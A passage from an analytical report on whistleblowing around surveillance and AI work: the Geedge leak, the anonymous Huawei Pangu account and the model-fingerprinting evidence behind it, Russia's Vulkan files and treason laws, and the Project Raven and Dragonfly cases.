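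Some people in the files, such as Fang, are public figures with power over the technology, while others were students. Wu points out that many of the MESA Lab's mentors and students appear in the authorship records for Geedge's code. Two weeks after the release, a company called Dynamic Internet Technology published a website charting individual programmers' contributions to the lab's code. A person's name on code shows that they worked on it, but not what they knew about its use or whether they could refuse. Such a record might even expose an engineer who had quietly objected or was thinking about speaking to a journalist.

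The people under surveillance may also be at risk. Global Voices reports that students at the MESA Lab received user data from Geedge's customers, and the release contains datasets that seem to come from monitoring real networks. Someone who searches these datasets for evidence against Geedge may also be searching through data about the people it monitored.

Sheffey and colleagues argue that the public interest outweighs any intellectual property concerns, and note that the data was already available from several places. The public interest argument is strong, given what the software does, but weighing that interest against a company's rights over its code is different from weighing it against an employee's safety. The data's availability is a better justification for studying the files than for the original release.

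Lantern tries to reduce the harm from its own use of the leak. It doesn't republish the raw files, and a finding that identifies someone stays private until a human reviewer has checked it and removed the name if the finding is just as useful without it. These rules can't protect anyone from people who download the original files, so they would have done more good if applied before the release.

Enlace Hacktivista could have replaced the programmers' real names with false ones before publishing the code. This would have preserved the history of changes, which the USENIX researchers used to reconstruct the product. It could have shared the network recordings and staff documents only with vetted researchers. Doing this for 600 gigabytes would have taken a lot of work, and automated redaction would have missed some names. But the reviewers had already spent most of a year with the material,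 and only part of it needed to be redacted or restricted.

### Whether any government changed course

The September 2025 investigations do not cover what governments did after publication, and they report few promising replies from before it. *Pakistan* (2025) says that Amnesty International wrote to nine government bodies. The Pakistani government did not answer, and the German and Canadian export control offices acknowledged the letters but did not answer the questions.

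Censorship continued in Pakistan and Myanmar after the first reports on the leak. Using the publicly released files, Sheffey and colleagues later found about 114,000 of the leaked domains blocked in Pakistan and 3,100 in Myanmar. They could not determine whose equipment did the blocking, so either country could have changed suppliers.

The United States loosened its chip export policy, which Benson and Goldstein see as the main constraint on Geedge's AI work. By their account, Washington approved sales of some more advanced chips to vetted Chinese customers, and Beijing then blocked the orders to encourage domestic production. Neither decision was a response to the leak.

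Pakistan's earlier filter used technology from Sandvine, a Canadian company that left in 2023 under pressure from American sanctions. Pakistan replaced it with Geedge, a Chinese company that was much harder to pressure from abroad. Geedge at first reused some of Sandvine's equipment.

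## The anonymous account of Huawei's Pangu model

In July 2025 someone who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu language models posted a long text on GitHub accusing colleagues of passing off other companies' models as their own. It is the closest known case to whistleblowing inside a Chinese lab that builds large language models. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the author worked at Huawei, but one of the models described in the post was free to download, so outsiders could test some of the claims.

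That model was Pangu Pro MoE. MoE stands for "mixture of experts", a design that splits a model into many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Huawei published its technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), in May and released the model on 30 June. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

Building on Qwen2.5-14B is legal, since Alibaba released it under a permissive licence that mainly requires users to keep the licence notices. Huawei was accused of hiding where its model came from. The model's origin mattered commercially because Huawei makes the Ascend chips, a domestic alternative to Nvidia's, and a good model trained on them from scratch would help Huawei sell them.

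### What HonestAGI measured

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, arranged in tables within successive layers. In HonestAGI's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) examined the attention weights, which control how a model relates the words in a text to one another. Each layer has four tables of attention weights. For each table, they calculated the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the numbers are spread. This gave four series of figures for each model, with one figure per layer. They then calculated the correlation between each Pangu series and the matching Qwen series. A correlation of 1 would mean that the spread rises and falls through the layers in exactly the same pattern in both models.

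The four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, which average 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

They also checked the method on models whose origins are public. Nvidia's Nemotron, a retrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1, kept almost the same pattern as the original. So did a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba made by "upcycling", which means copying the weights of a finished model into a larger one and training it further. HonestAGI believed Huawei had upcycled Qwen2.5-14B in the same way.

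However, the measure discards nearly all the information in a model, so it can mislead. Any two series that climb steadily will correlate strongly. For example, spreads of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one model and 10, 20, 30 and 45 in another have a correlation of 0.99. Unrelated models might share such a trend because their developers used similar designs and training methods.

The comparison group was also narrow. Apart from Pangu, every model descended from the work of Alibaba, Meta or the Allen Institute for AI, so the usual range of 0.3 to 0.7 is weak evidence of how closely models from independent developers resemble each other. Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, which makes 0.927 look less unusual.

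The paper has other weaknesses. It puts Pangu's training data at 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in one place and 15 trillion in another. It also says the model's main contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct", but statistics about a model's weights can't show what its contributors knew. The six named authors list no employer.

### Huawei's denial and a better test

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed the model, denied plagiarism on 5 July. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab said it had developed and trained Pangu Pro MoE on Ascend chips and had followed the relevant standards when using others' open-source code. Both points could be true even if HonestAGI was right, because code is separate from weights, and engineers can continue training someone else's weights on Ascend. But Huawei also said it had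 trained the model independently, which contradicts the accusation.

Much better evidence came in August from *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025). Zhang, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warned that existing tests can wrongly flag models that were merely trained on similar data. One such test, REEF, gave scores above 0.8 to some layers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which are unrelated.

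Zhang's own test compares the models' weights. A model stores each token as a list of numbers, one for each internal channel. Zhang took the 101,486 tokens that Pangu and Qwen had in common and calculated the rotation that best turned one model's lists into the other's. This rotation looks random for unrelated models, but if one model was derived from the other, it is close to a one-to-one matching between their channels, possibly in a different order.

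A score, c, measures how close the rotation comes to such a matching. For models with n channels, the probability that unrelated models would reach a score of c is at most about n! × e^(−c²/2), where n! is the number of possible orders of the channels. Pangu and Qwen, which both have 5,120 channels, scored 3,862 out of a possible 5,120. By this formula, unrelated models of that size should almost never score above about 280.

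Zhang put the probability of getting this result by chance at less than 1 in 10^3,000,000, and acknowledged that rounding errors make the true probability much larger, though still tiny. Even half the score would be far above 280. Similar training data can't explain the result either, because small models that Zhang trained on the same data from different random starting points did not match.

The test doesn't show which model came first, so Zhang relied on the dates. Pangu appeared about nine months after Qwen, and Zhang concluded that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights. HonestAGI's central claim is therefore very probably right, although its own evidence was weaker than it believed.

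### What the author alleged

After Huawei's denial, the anonymous text appeared on GitHub under the account name "HW-whistleblower". The author begins by claiming to belong to the Pangu team at Noah's Ark Lab, according to the translation quoted in dworks's *Huawei Accused of Cloning and Renaming Qwen and DeepSeek Models*. In July 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's newsletter *INSIDE AI #16* summarised the text in English and cautioned that it might contain translation errors.

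The account alleges that the Small Model Lab took weights from competitors and presented the results as Huawei's work, a practice the newsletter translates as "shelling". The lab did this first with Qwen 2.5, and then with DeepSeek-V3 to get a larger model with 718 billion parameters running. This let it show fast progress with few constraints. Meanwhile, a unit called the Fourth Column struggled to train two models from scratch on Ascend chips, with 135 billion and 718 billion parameters. It succeeded, but the author complained of a double standard in who received computing power and other resources.

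The author had also heard from colleagues that people had tried to "wash away the Qwen watermark", partly by deliberately training on dirty data. The author added that this made Pangu a special case for research into models' origins: "Future new lineage detection methods can be tested on it." Zhang tested such a method on Pangu the following month.

| Claim | What could confirm it | Public evidence |
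|---|---|---|
| Pangu Pro MoE contains Qwen's weights | Comparing the two released models | Strong, from Zhang's test |
| The Small Model Lab was responsible | Internal records or other witnesses | The author's word |
| The lab later reused DeepSeek-V3 | Comparing the right 718-billion-parameter model with DeepSeek-V3 | The author's word; Zhang did not test it |
| Staff tried to hide the traces of Qwen | Training records and messages | Second-hand, by the author's own account |
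| The Fourth Column trained its models from scratch | Training logs and saved intermediate versions | The author's word |
| The author worked on Pangu | A check by a journalist or another trusted recipient | None |

Zhang's result supports the first claim but does little to show that the author was an insider. HonestAGI had already made that claim publicly, so an outsider could have written an account based on it. The names of internal units and the rivalry between them are harder to invent, but a former employee or a well-informed competitor might also know them.

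Zhang classifies the Pangu case as "comprehensive obfuscation", a mixture of changes that can disguise a copy. This is consistent with the story about hiding Qwen's traces, but developers also enlarge models and train them further for ordinary engineering reasons, and doing so changes the weights too.

The author seems to have been motivated partly by resentment on behalf of people who had done the harder work and received less for it, and partly by the hope that Huawei's chips would one day match Nvidia's for training. The author was therefore attacking the company's managers while supporting one of its main goals.

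The author withheld their name, which suggests that they expected retaliation. They express sympathy for the Fourth Column and report the concealment second-hand, so an investigator would probably start with people in or near that unit. The newsletter's summary mentions no leaked files. If the author wrote only from memory, investigators could not trace them through document access logs, but readers had less reason to believe the account. Describing unpublished technical work could lead to a trade secrets claim even if no files were leaked.

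### Why GitHub

An internal complaint would have had little chance of success, because it would have gone to the same organisation it was about. Wang Yunhe, the head of Pangu, was also the director of Noah's Ark Lab. After 5 July, a complaint would also have contradicted the lab's public statement.

GitHub belongs to Microsoft, an American company, but programmers in China use it every day. Blocking the whole site would cut them off from code they need for work. Connections to GitHub are encrypted, so censors cannot easily block a single page.

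Chinese technology workers had already used GitHub in 2019 to gather complaints about "996", a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. thevergetoday's *Chinese developers github protest long work hours*, a copy of an article from The Verge, describes GitHub as offering vulnerable workers unusual privacy and resistance to censorship. In 2020 people used the site to preserve Chinese reporting on the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Mind Matters' *China: COVID-19's True History Finds an Unlikely Home*. Zheng and Gao (2024), in *A treasure trove of allegedly leaked documents on GitHub*, reported that the i-Soon files appeared there too.

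GitHub was a particularly good place to post an accusation of copying because some of its readers could test it. In 2024 a user posted evidence there that the makers of Llama3-V had copied MiniCPM, a Chinese model. MiniCPM's developers had trained it to read rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, so researchers could check the claim by testing whether Llama3-V could read them too. Huawei had published Pangu's weights on GitCode, a Chinese code-sharing site, so anyone with the skills could examine them without the author's help.

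Texts on GitHub are also easy to copy, which protects them from deletion. By 8 July the GitHub account that hosted HonestAGI's paper no longer existed, according to Trivium China's *Is Huawei’s Pangu model a Qwen knockoff?* (2025). It is unclear who deleted it or why. The paper survived elsewhere, and *Who Built This Model?* (2026), a study of tracing models' origins, still cited it in August 2026. Any GitHub user can duplicate a project with a few clicks, and at least one user has a public copy of the anonymous text about Pangu. But an author who later notices a detail that identifies them can't recall the copies, and neither can a colleague whom the text falsely accuses.

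GitHub normally holds an email address and connection records for each account, so an author who wants to hide their identity from GitHub has to take precautions. GitHub also doesn't check whether authors work where they claim to. A journalist could have confirmed this author's job while keeping their name confidential, which would have filled the biggest gap in the evidence.

### What followed

Neither Huawei nor any Chinese regulator appears to have announced an investigation, and there is no public news of the author. Huawei may have identified and punished them quietly, or may never have found out who they were.

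Huawei reorganised the Pangu team later in 2025. Digitimes' *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit* reports that many in the market took this as a sign that senior executives were dissatisfied. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, took charge of Pangu that autumn. At a company conference in 2026, he acknowledged that the model had not performed well enough. The article argues that the dispute damaged Pangu's reputation among developers, though it misdates the dispute to 2024.

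Wang left Huawei in 2026 after nearly nine years and founded an AI agent start-up. Digitimes' *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* links his departure to renewed attention to the dispute, but does not report that the dispute caused him to leave. Many senior AI researchers in China were leaving large companies for start-ups at the time, and Pangu was already losing ground to Qwen and DeepSeek, which would be enough to explain a change of leadership.

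Huawei also promised to publish more of its work with the next version, openPangu 2.0, including the code for the first stage of training. This could make claims of originality easier to check, but Huawei presented it as a way to attract developers and did not mention the accusations.

### Why this was safer than accusing the state

Huawei had allegedly taken credit for the work of Alibaba, another large Chinese company. Nothing in the account criticised the Communist Party or revealed a government project. Officials who want Chinese chips to replace Nvidia's even have a reason to welcome such a disclosure, because they need to know whether Huawei can train large models from scratch on its own hardware.

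The public discussion in China fits this. Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, reported both HonestAGI's accusation and Huawei's denial, and Zhang, who listed a Beijing university as an affiliation, published evidence against Huawei. An employee who disclosed Huawei's work for the police on recognising Uyghurs could hardly expect a similar debate, because the customer would be the state and the files might be state secrets.

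But accusing Huawei isn't safe either. The website China Heritage published a translation of Dasheng's *The Other China* with an editorial note that calls the company "untouchable" because it is both a business and a pillar of the state. Officials could treat an attack on its flagship AI project as an attack on China's effort to do without American technology. They apparently haven't acted against the anonymous author, perhaps because they tolerate the account, haven't identified who wrote it or have decided to leave the matter to Huawei.

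The case is a poor guide to how a safety disclosure would fare. Nobody accused Huawei of releasing a dangerous model or hiding a failed safety test. Outsiders could check the claim about Qwen because Huawei had published the weights, but weights don't show whether managers ignored a warning or whether a model damaged internal systems during training. That evidence is usually in logs and messages, so a safety whistleblower would often have to copy internal files, at much greater legal risk, or ask strangers to believe an unsigned account. There also might not be a rival company with an interest in the truth, or researchers eager to try out a new test.

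## The Vulkan files and the law in Russia

The Pangu account was published without files, so readers had to take most of it on trust. In a Russian case that began in 2022, an anonymous source gave a journalist more than 5,000 pages from NTC Vulkan, a Moscow contractor that wrote software for the military and the security services. Vulkan's engineers built tools for surveillance and automated propaganda. Although the company is not an AI laboratory, a Russian AI developer with something to disclose would face the same laws.

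### How the files reached a German reporter

The source contacted the German journalist Hannes Munzinger in February 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine. Munzinger was then working for the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, according to Dark Reading's *Vulkan Playbook Leak Exposes Russia's Plans for Worldwide Cyberwar* (2023). The source was angry about the invasion and wanted the public to see "what is happening behind closed doors", as quoted in Paper Trail Media's *Vulkan Files*. Paper Trail Media led the investigation with the magazine *Der Spiegel*.

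Munzinger told a podcast from the Investigative Journalism Bureau, a Canadian reporting group, that he noticed the number 74455 in the documents. It designates the military intelligence unit known as Sandworm, which Western analysts blame for attacks on Ukraine's power grid. The source said that Russian intelligence was hiding behind Vulkan.

*Der Spiegel* counted 1,000 documents with 5,299 pages of project plans, instructions and internal emails from 2016 to 2021, according to The CyberWire's *Ukraine at D+400* (2023). A team of 22 journalists, researchers and other experts took more than a year to translate and check them. They started with automatic translation, but later needed Russian speakers and people who knew how the intelligence services work. Eleven news organisations began publishing their reports on 30 March 2023.

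Officials from five Western intelligence agencies and several security firms reviewed excerpts and thought they were authentic, according to Silicon UK's *Leaked Vulkan Files Reveal Kremlin’s Cyberwarfare Tactics*. The agencies had an interest in embarrassing Russia. SecurityWeek reports that the American security firm Mandiant also believed the documents were legitimate. But the reviewers had manuals and contracts rather than source code, so they could not run Vulkan's software and compare it with a live system, as researchers later did with Geedge's. Neither Vulkan nor Russian officials answered the journalists' questions.

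The source said they intended to "vanish like a ghost" and refused to identify themselves even to Munzinger, so nobody could force the reporter to reveal the source's name. But this also means the public can't be sure who the source was. CPO Magazine's *Vulkan Files* describes a former employee, but nobody has publicly confirmed this.

If the source did work at Vulkan, there were few possible suspects, because the company had just over 130 employees, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023). The files end in 2021, so investigators would probably look first at people who left around then. The source later described cutting ties with their previous life. Paper Trail Media published only a small selection of the documents and changed or removed their metadata, the hidden details that can reveal who made or copied a file. This was much safer for the source and Vulkan's staff than the release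 of Geedge's raw files, but it left outsiders with less to check.

### What Vulkan was building

The most relevant system is Amezit, which Vulkan developed for the Defence Ministry. Re: Russia's *The 'Vulkan' leak* (2023) explains that it was meant to let the ministry monitor everyone using the internet in a chosen territory, block unwanted sites and push approved content to users. Another part of Amezit let an operator create hundreds of bot accounts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that posted, liked and commented like real people. Banks of SIM cards supplied the phone numbers needed to register the accounts.

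There is no documented case of the ministry using Amezit to isolate a territory's internet. There is better evidence that the bots were used. According to Re: Russia, operators first tested them in a Twitter campaign against Barack Obama and then used them against Hillary Clinton before the 2016 American election. Later campaigns denied that Russian bombing had killed civilians in Syria and tried to sway Armenia's 2017 parliamentary election. But Mandiant found no evidence of how or when any of the tools might be used. The claims about particular campaigns are therefore less certain than the fact that Vulkan had a customer, since Dark Reading reports that the documents prove the programs were ordered, tested and paid for.

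Fraction, a project aimed at Russians themselves, searched social media for keywords that might indicate political opposition. It included tools to judge a post's attitude and whether it threatened the government. Another system, Scan, collected details of weaknesses in computer networks around the world for hackers to use later. Sandworm's unit commissioned at least part of it. Much of the Scan documentation concerns how to structure databases, so a programmer could have worked on Scan without learning what the data was for.

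The engineers who worked on Krystal-2B, a training platform, would have found that harder. Its exercises included making trains collide and overfilling tanks on pipelines. Mandiant acknowledged that the platform might be for defensive training.

### Machine learning at the internet regulator

A separate leak dealt more directly with AI. In February 2023, *Inside the Censorship Machine*, by the Russian investigative outlet IStories, drew on internal documents from Roskomnadzor, Russia's internet regulator. In meeting remarks written for him by an employee, Ruslan Nesterenko, the acting head of a centre under the regulator, said that the centre had already done research towards programs based on machine learning and neural networks. IStories concluded that the aim was to watch known activists and almost any other Russian who speaks out on social networks. The remarks are evidence that the centre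 had done research, but they do not show that it had finished a system.

Agentstvo, another Russian outlet, describes the archive as hacked, so the disclosure does not seem to have come from the people who did that research. The case therefore provides little evidence of whether the regulator's own developers objected.

In May 2026 VSquare, an investigative outlet covering Central Europe, reported on leaked files about a secret university department that trains military hackers. The files include its curricula and lists of students and teachers. Their source isn't publicly known, and the department is not an AI, face recognition or internet company. Vulkan is the more useful case for developers because its source at least explained why they acted.

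### Treason and "confidential cooperation"

A Vulkan engineer who gave classified specifications to a German newspaper could be charged with treason. Article 275 of the Criminal Code, as amended by the Russian Federation's *Федеральный закон от 14.07.2022 № 260-ФЗ* (2022), covers citizens who pass state secrets learned at work to a foreign state or a "foreign organisation". Giving a foreign organisation money or advice is treason only if it assists activity against Russia's security. That condition does not apply to passing secrets, so it would be hard for the engineer to defend the disclosure by arguing that the newspaper meant Russia no harm.

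The same package created Article 275.1, which can apply to people who have passed on no secrets. It punishes a citizen who establishes and maintains "confidential" cooperation with a representative of a foreign state or organisation to help with activity the citizen knows is against Russia's security. Journalists routinely promise their sources confidentiality, and under this article the promise could be evidence against the source. People are exempt if they report the contact to the authorities voluntarily and in time, and have not carried out any task. A developer who had second thoughts could use this exemption only by telling the authorities about the reporter.

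The main offences are these:

| Article | Conduct | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| 275 | Treason, including passing state secrets to a foreign state or organisation | 12 years to life |
| 275.1 | Confidential cooperation with a foreign state or organisation | 3–8 years |
| 283 | Disclosing state secrets, where it is not treason or espionage | Up to 4 years; 3–7 with grave consequences |
| 283.2 | Leaving Russia in knowing breach of an exit restriction | Up to 3 years; 3–7 for an organised group |
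| 283.2 | Unlawfully taking or sending state secrets abroad, where it is not treason or espionage | Up to 4 years; 3–7 for an organised group |
| 284.1 | Taking part in an "undesirable organisation" after an earlier penalty for doing so | Up to 4 years |

When the Vulkan source first wrote to Munzinger, Article 275.1 did not exist and the maximum sentence for treason was 20 years. Russia raised the maximum to life in April 2023, a month after the reports appeared.

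Mediazona's *Russia’s “treason‑lite” law* (2025) found that 101 cases under Article 275.1 reached the courts in three years, with 82 convictions. In some of them, officers of the FSB, the domestic security service, posed as foreigners. The first person charged, the former prison service employee Pavel Pishchulin, received five years for corresponding with an FSB officer who pretended to work for Ukrainian intelligence. The court said this was not entrapment because the FSB already had information about his contacts. Yevgeny Smirnov, a lawyer with the human rights group First Department, believes that over half of the cases follow a similar pattern. The stings Mediazona describes imitated Ukrainian contacts, but a developer who approaches a supposed foreign journalist online would have to consider that the journalist might also be an FSB officer.

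The defence has few ways to contest the case in court. A typical case rests on a classified FSB memo linking the foreign contact to an intelligence agency and, if any information was shared, a secret expert opinion on how sensitive it was. Defence lawyers can't commission their own expert opinion.

### How many people Russia convicts

In the first half of 2026, Russian courts convicted 273 people of treason, espionage, confidential cooperation or assisting the enemy, by First Department's count. That was 26% more than in the same period of 2025, according to Memorial's *Number of ‘high treason’ and ‘espionage’ cases this year exceeds total* (2026). The average sentence was close to 16 years. Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, courts had convicted 170 people in total. Of the 110 people convicted in the first quarter of 2026, 99 were found guilty of treason and only four of confidential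 cooperation, The Insider reports.

Russia's Supreme Court reported 219 treason verdicts for 2025, along with 29 for cooperation with foreigners and 14 for espionage, according to The Insider's *Russia’s Supreme Court reports 460% increase in treason convictions over two years*. First Department counted 468 convictions that year, a total that also includes assisting an adversary. Its founder, the lawyer Ivan Pavlov, suspects that officials halved the official numbers because so many convictions had become embarrassing. Both counts have risen steeply since the invasion. Pavlov also told the European Union's asylum agency that the last known acquittal for treason was in 1999, according to EUAA's *Treason*.

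Few of these defendants resemble whistleblowers. "Siding with the enemy", for example by trying to join the Ukrainian army, accounted for 59% of treason cases between February 2022 and December 2024. More than half of the people convicted in early 2026 also faced terrorism or sabotage charges. First Department mentions IT workers among those convicted in 2025, but their occupation doesn't show what they did. The courts concealed the names of 74% of those convicted in the first half of 2026, so a developer could have been jailed for sending files to a newspaper without the public knowing.

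### Outlets that might receive a disclosure

Russian investigative outlets in exile would be natural recipients of a leak, because their reporters know the language and the institutions. The government uses two labels against them, one of which is "foreign agent". An outlet or journalist with this label must mark its publications with it and file reports on its activities, and can face criminal charges for evading these duties. The label does not by itself make it a crime for others to talk to them.

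"Undesirable organisation" is the more dangerous label for a source, because it bans the organisation's work in Russia and makes taking part in it an offence. IStories, the Russian partner in the Vulkan investigation, has had this status since March 2022. The Insider received it that July and the news site Meduza in January 2023. Under Article 284.1, taking part is a crime only for someone who has already been penalised for similar conduct or convicted under the article. A first offence usually brings a fine of 5,000 to 15,000 roubles (about $70 to $210). Even if officials counted sending documents as taking part, a source with no such record would have much more to fear from Articles 275 and 275.1.

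A Western newspaper without either label is still a foreign organisation under those two articles. A court sentenced the journalist Nika Novak to four years for "confidential cooperation" with a regional project of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, an American-funded broadcaster, and confiscated half a million roubles she had earned from this work. Investigators had accused her of "biased coverage" of Russian society and politics. As of September 2025, Mediazona knew of no other journalist prosecuted under the article for working with newsrooms abroad. Novak was a contributor rather than a source, but prosecutors who treat openly published journalism as secret cooperation could easily do the same with a leak.

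Meeting a foreign reporter inside Russia is risky for both the source and the reporter. In the week the Vulkan reports came out, the FSB arrested Evan Gershkovich of *The Wall Street Journal* and accused him of espionage.

### Proposals to protect people who report corruption

In 2017 the Russian government sent parliament a bill to protect people who report corruption, including employees of private companies. It would have offered confidentiality, free legal help and some protection against dismissal. The bill passed its first reading that December, but parliament dropped it in 2019.

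Russia's remaining protections are mainly for public servants. The 2008 anti-corruption law requires them to report attempts to draw them into corruption and places those who do so under state protection. It does not protect developers at private contractors. Even the abandoned bill would have done little for AI safety, because it dealt with corruption. It might have covered a report that a manager had bribed an official to approve a dangerous model, but not a report that a manager had ignored a failed test.

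A better corruption law would not have solved the main problem for Vulkan's engineers either. The Defence Ministry wanted Amezit, and the project was objectionable whether or not anyone paid a bribe.

### Leaving Russia first

Many developers left after the invasion. Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists had gone abroad that year and not returned, and that about 80% of them still worked for Russian companies. He had reasons to play down the loss, so the share who no longer worked for Russian companies may have been higher than 20%.

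Russia can bar people who were cleared for the two highest categories of state secrets from leaving the country for up to five years after they last saw such material, according to an official notice published by Galichsky District. A commission usually decides this when the employee leaves the job, and the employee has to sign to acknowledge the decision. Vulkan was one of about a dozen contractors licensed for classified military and state work, so some of its engineers were probably subject to these rules. A consumer software developer with no clearance could have left in 2022 without facing this restriction.

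Gleb Karakulov, who had set up secure communications for Vladimir Putin, was one of the few Russians of rank to flee and speak publicly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘He’s a war criminal’* (2023). He opposed the invasion of Ukraine and feared dying in it. From abroad he could use his own name and call Putin a war criminal, though he acknowledged the risk to his family. An audience can judge a named witness with a known job more easily than an anonymous one, and reporters can ask him further questions.

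Leaving also cuts a developer off from new information. The Vulkan files end in 2021, and the Amezit documents that Mandiant examined dated from 2016 to 2018. Someone who left such a project in 2022 could still explain its purpose and design, but would have no direct knowledge of what the customer did with it afterwards. Emigrants who kept working remotely for Russian firms may know more, but their employers can see which files they open. And if the developers who most disliked the war were the most likely to leave, fewer potential whistleblowers remain.

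Going home can be dangerous even for people who have disclosed nothing. In August 2025 a court sentenced an IT specialist to 15 years for treason after he returned from abroad. He had donated $500 to a Ukrainian foundation in the first days of the invasion.

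## Foreign staff on projects for authoritarian states: Project Raven and Dragonfly

Vulkan's engineers were Russians working for their own government, so they had to emigrate to escape its reach. Foreigners who build systems for an authoritarian state hold another country's passport and may have a government at home that will listen to them. Project Raven was a hacking unit in Abu Dhabi that employed former American intelligence staff. Dragonfly was Google's plan for a censored search engine in China. Neither project trained frontier AI models, though Google's search technology used AI. Raven's staff lived in the country they worked for, while much of the work on Dragonfly took place in California.

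### Lori Stroud's account of Project Raven

Lori Stroud, a former analyst at the US National Security Agency, moved to Abu Dhabi in 2014 to join Project Raven. She worked for CyberPoint, a Maryland contractor. Reuters published her account in January 2019, after also interviewing other former team members and reading internal emails.

By this account, managers gave her two briefings on her first day. In the first, they described a purely defensive mission to protect the United Arab Emirates (UAE) from hackers. They then told her that this was a cover story. In the second, they said that Raven was the offensive arm of an Emirati intelligence agency and that the government would never acknowledge it.

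Former operatives told Reuters they had believed the work was legal because superiors promised them the US government had approved it, according to Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI*. This belief had some basis while CyberPoint held the contract. The company had State Department export licences, and a 2014 agreement under them barred everyone involved from targeting Americans, according to facts the U.S. Department of Justice (2021) later filed in court.

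Raven spied on critics of the UAE's rulers as well as on militants and other governments. One target, the Emirati human rights campaigner Ahmed Mansoor, was sentenced to ten years in prison in 2018. Stroud knew that Raven targeted activists and journalists, but she regarded the work as an intelligence mission and stayed.

Around the start of 2016, the UAE transferred the project to DarkMatter, an Emirati company, and Stroud moved with it. That year FBI agents approached her at an airport near Washington and asked about her work. She refused to tell them anything, partly because she feared that the UAE was watching her.

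In spring 2017 she came across a page from an American's passport in Raven's system. She emailed her supervisors, who replied that it had been collected by mistake and would be deleted. She then looked through a list of targeting requests that normally only Emirati staff used, and found two more Americans. An Emirati colleague rebuked her for opening the list. Days later she found three more Americans, listed as journalists, in a category reserved for US citizens.

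Stroud took this to Marc Baier, the American manager who had recruited her. She said he played it down and asked her to drop it. When she kept asking questions, her superiors put her on leave, took her phones and passport, and had her escorted from the building. She could not leave the country for two months. After returning to the United States, she contacted the FBI agents she had met at the airport. Reuters reported that four other former employees and internal emails supported her account of these events.

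The internal channel failed because the managers who received her complaint were running the operation. Complaining to the government in Abu Dhabi would not have helped either, because it was the customer. Her American passport may have helped persuade the Emiratis to let her go, but she could not use it while they were holding it.

An Emirati colleague with the same concerns would have had no foreign police force to call. The FBI also had an obvious interest in the surveillance of Americans, which finally made Stroud object. If she had complained in 2015 about the spying on Mansoor, American officials might well have answered that the State Department had licensed the programme.

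### What American prosecutors did to three of her colleagues

In September 2021 Baier and two other former members of the team, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, signed a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors charged them with conspiracy to break export rules and conspiracy to commit computer and access device fraud, but agreed to drop the charges if the three met certain conditions for three years.

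The men admitted the facts under oath. The court papers omit DarkMatter's name, but a U.S. Department of State (2023) document about one of the three identifies it. DarkMatter lacked the expertise to run hacking operations and acquired it partly by hiring CyberPoint's American managers at higher pay. CyberPoint and its lawyers warned the three, orally and in writing, that Americans could not legally do the same work for DarkMatter without a new licence. Nobody in the unit applied for one. During the handover in early 2016, the new managers got CyberPoint employees to reveal details of the licensed work, although some of them protested.

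CyberPoint warned other staff too, so at least some of those who moved to DarkMatter had reason to doubt that the US government approved. People DarkMatter later recruited from elsewhere may have heard only the managers' assurances.

The team later built Karma, a system that could break into an iPhone without the owner tapping on anything. DarkMatter bought Karma's core, code that exploits software flaws, from two American companies, paying about $750,000 for the first exploit and over $1.3 million for a package containing the second. The second version of Karma succeeded in 90–95% of attempts.

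The seller of the second exploit had told Baier that it was in a lightly controlled export category. But the team combined it with spying software, an operator's interface and servers that hid where the attacks came from. In 2019 the State Department's licensing office concluded that helping foreigners to build or use the resulting system was a "defense service" that required a licence. Developers can therefore need a licence to work on a system for foreigners even if its components are easy to export. The same regulations apply to Americans wherever they work, and also cover software specially designed for intelligence purposes that analyses intercepted signals. They could therefore apply to an American who builds an AI model to sort through phone traffic for a foreign spy agency.

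Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000. These sums equal the minimum gains, after federal income tax, that the men admitted to, so the penalties were meant to take away what they had earned. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* also required them to cooperate with the FBI, give up their security clearances and never seek new U.S. ones. They may never again work for the UAE's security agencies. For the three years, they needed approval for any job involving hacking, and the agreement counted paid talks and memoirs as jobs.

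The agreement protects only these three men. Stroud had also worked for DarkMatter without a licence for more than a year, so when she went to the FBI, she gave it evidence about her own conduct. Prosecutors have not publicly charged her. The export offence requires a wilful violation, which is easier to prove against managers who ignored a lawyer's warning than against an analyst whose boss told her everything was approved.

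That defence gets weaker as a worker learns more. Someone who asks whether a project is legal, hears that it isn't and carries on is in a worse position than someone who never asked. This creates a perverse incentive not to ask, but staying quiet doesn't solve the problem for a worker who already has doubts. The sensible order is to see a lawyer in their home country, then stop the work, then approach investigators. Non-Americans may also be liable, because the American computer crime law covers many computers outside the United States and applies regardless of the hacker's nationality.

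Victims can sue as well. Loujain al-Hathloul, a Saudi women's rights activist, has sued DarkMatter and the three men in an American court over the alleged hacking of her phone.

When the settlement came out, Stroud praised the FBI but said that investigative journalism had been the most significant catalyst. The prosecutors acted more than four years after she found the Americans' names and more than two years after Reuters published her story.

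### How Google's staff learned about Dragonfly

Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 to 2010, then withdrew, citing Chinese censorship and hacking. In early August 2018 The Intercept, an American investigative news site, revealed that the company was planning to return with an app that would remove banned websites from its results and show no results for some searches. The report drew on confidential documents and an anonymous source, who objected to large companies and governments "collaborating in the oppression of their people" and feared that other countries would copy the arrangement.

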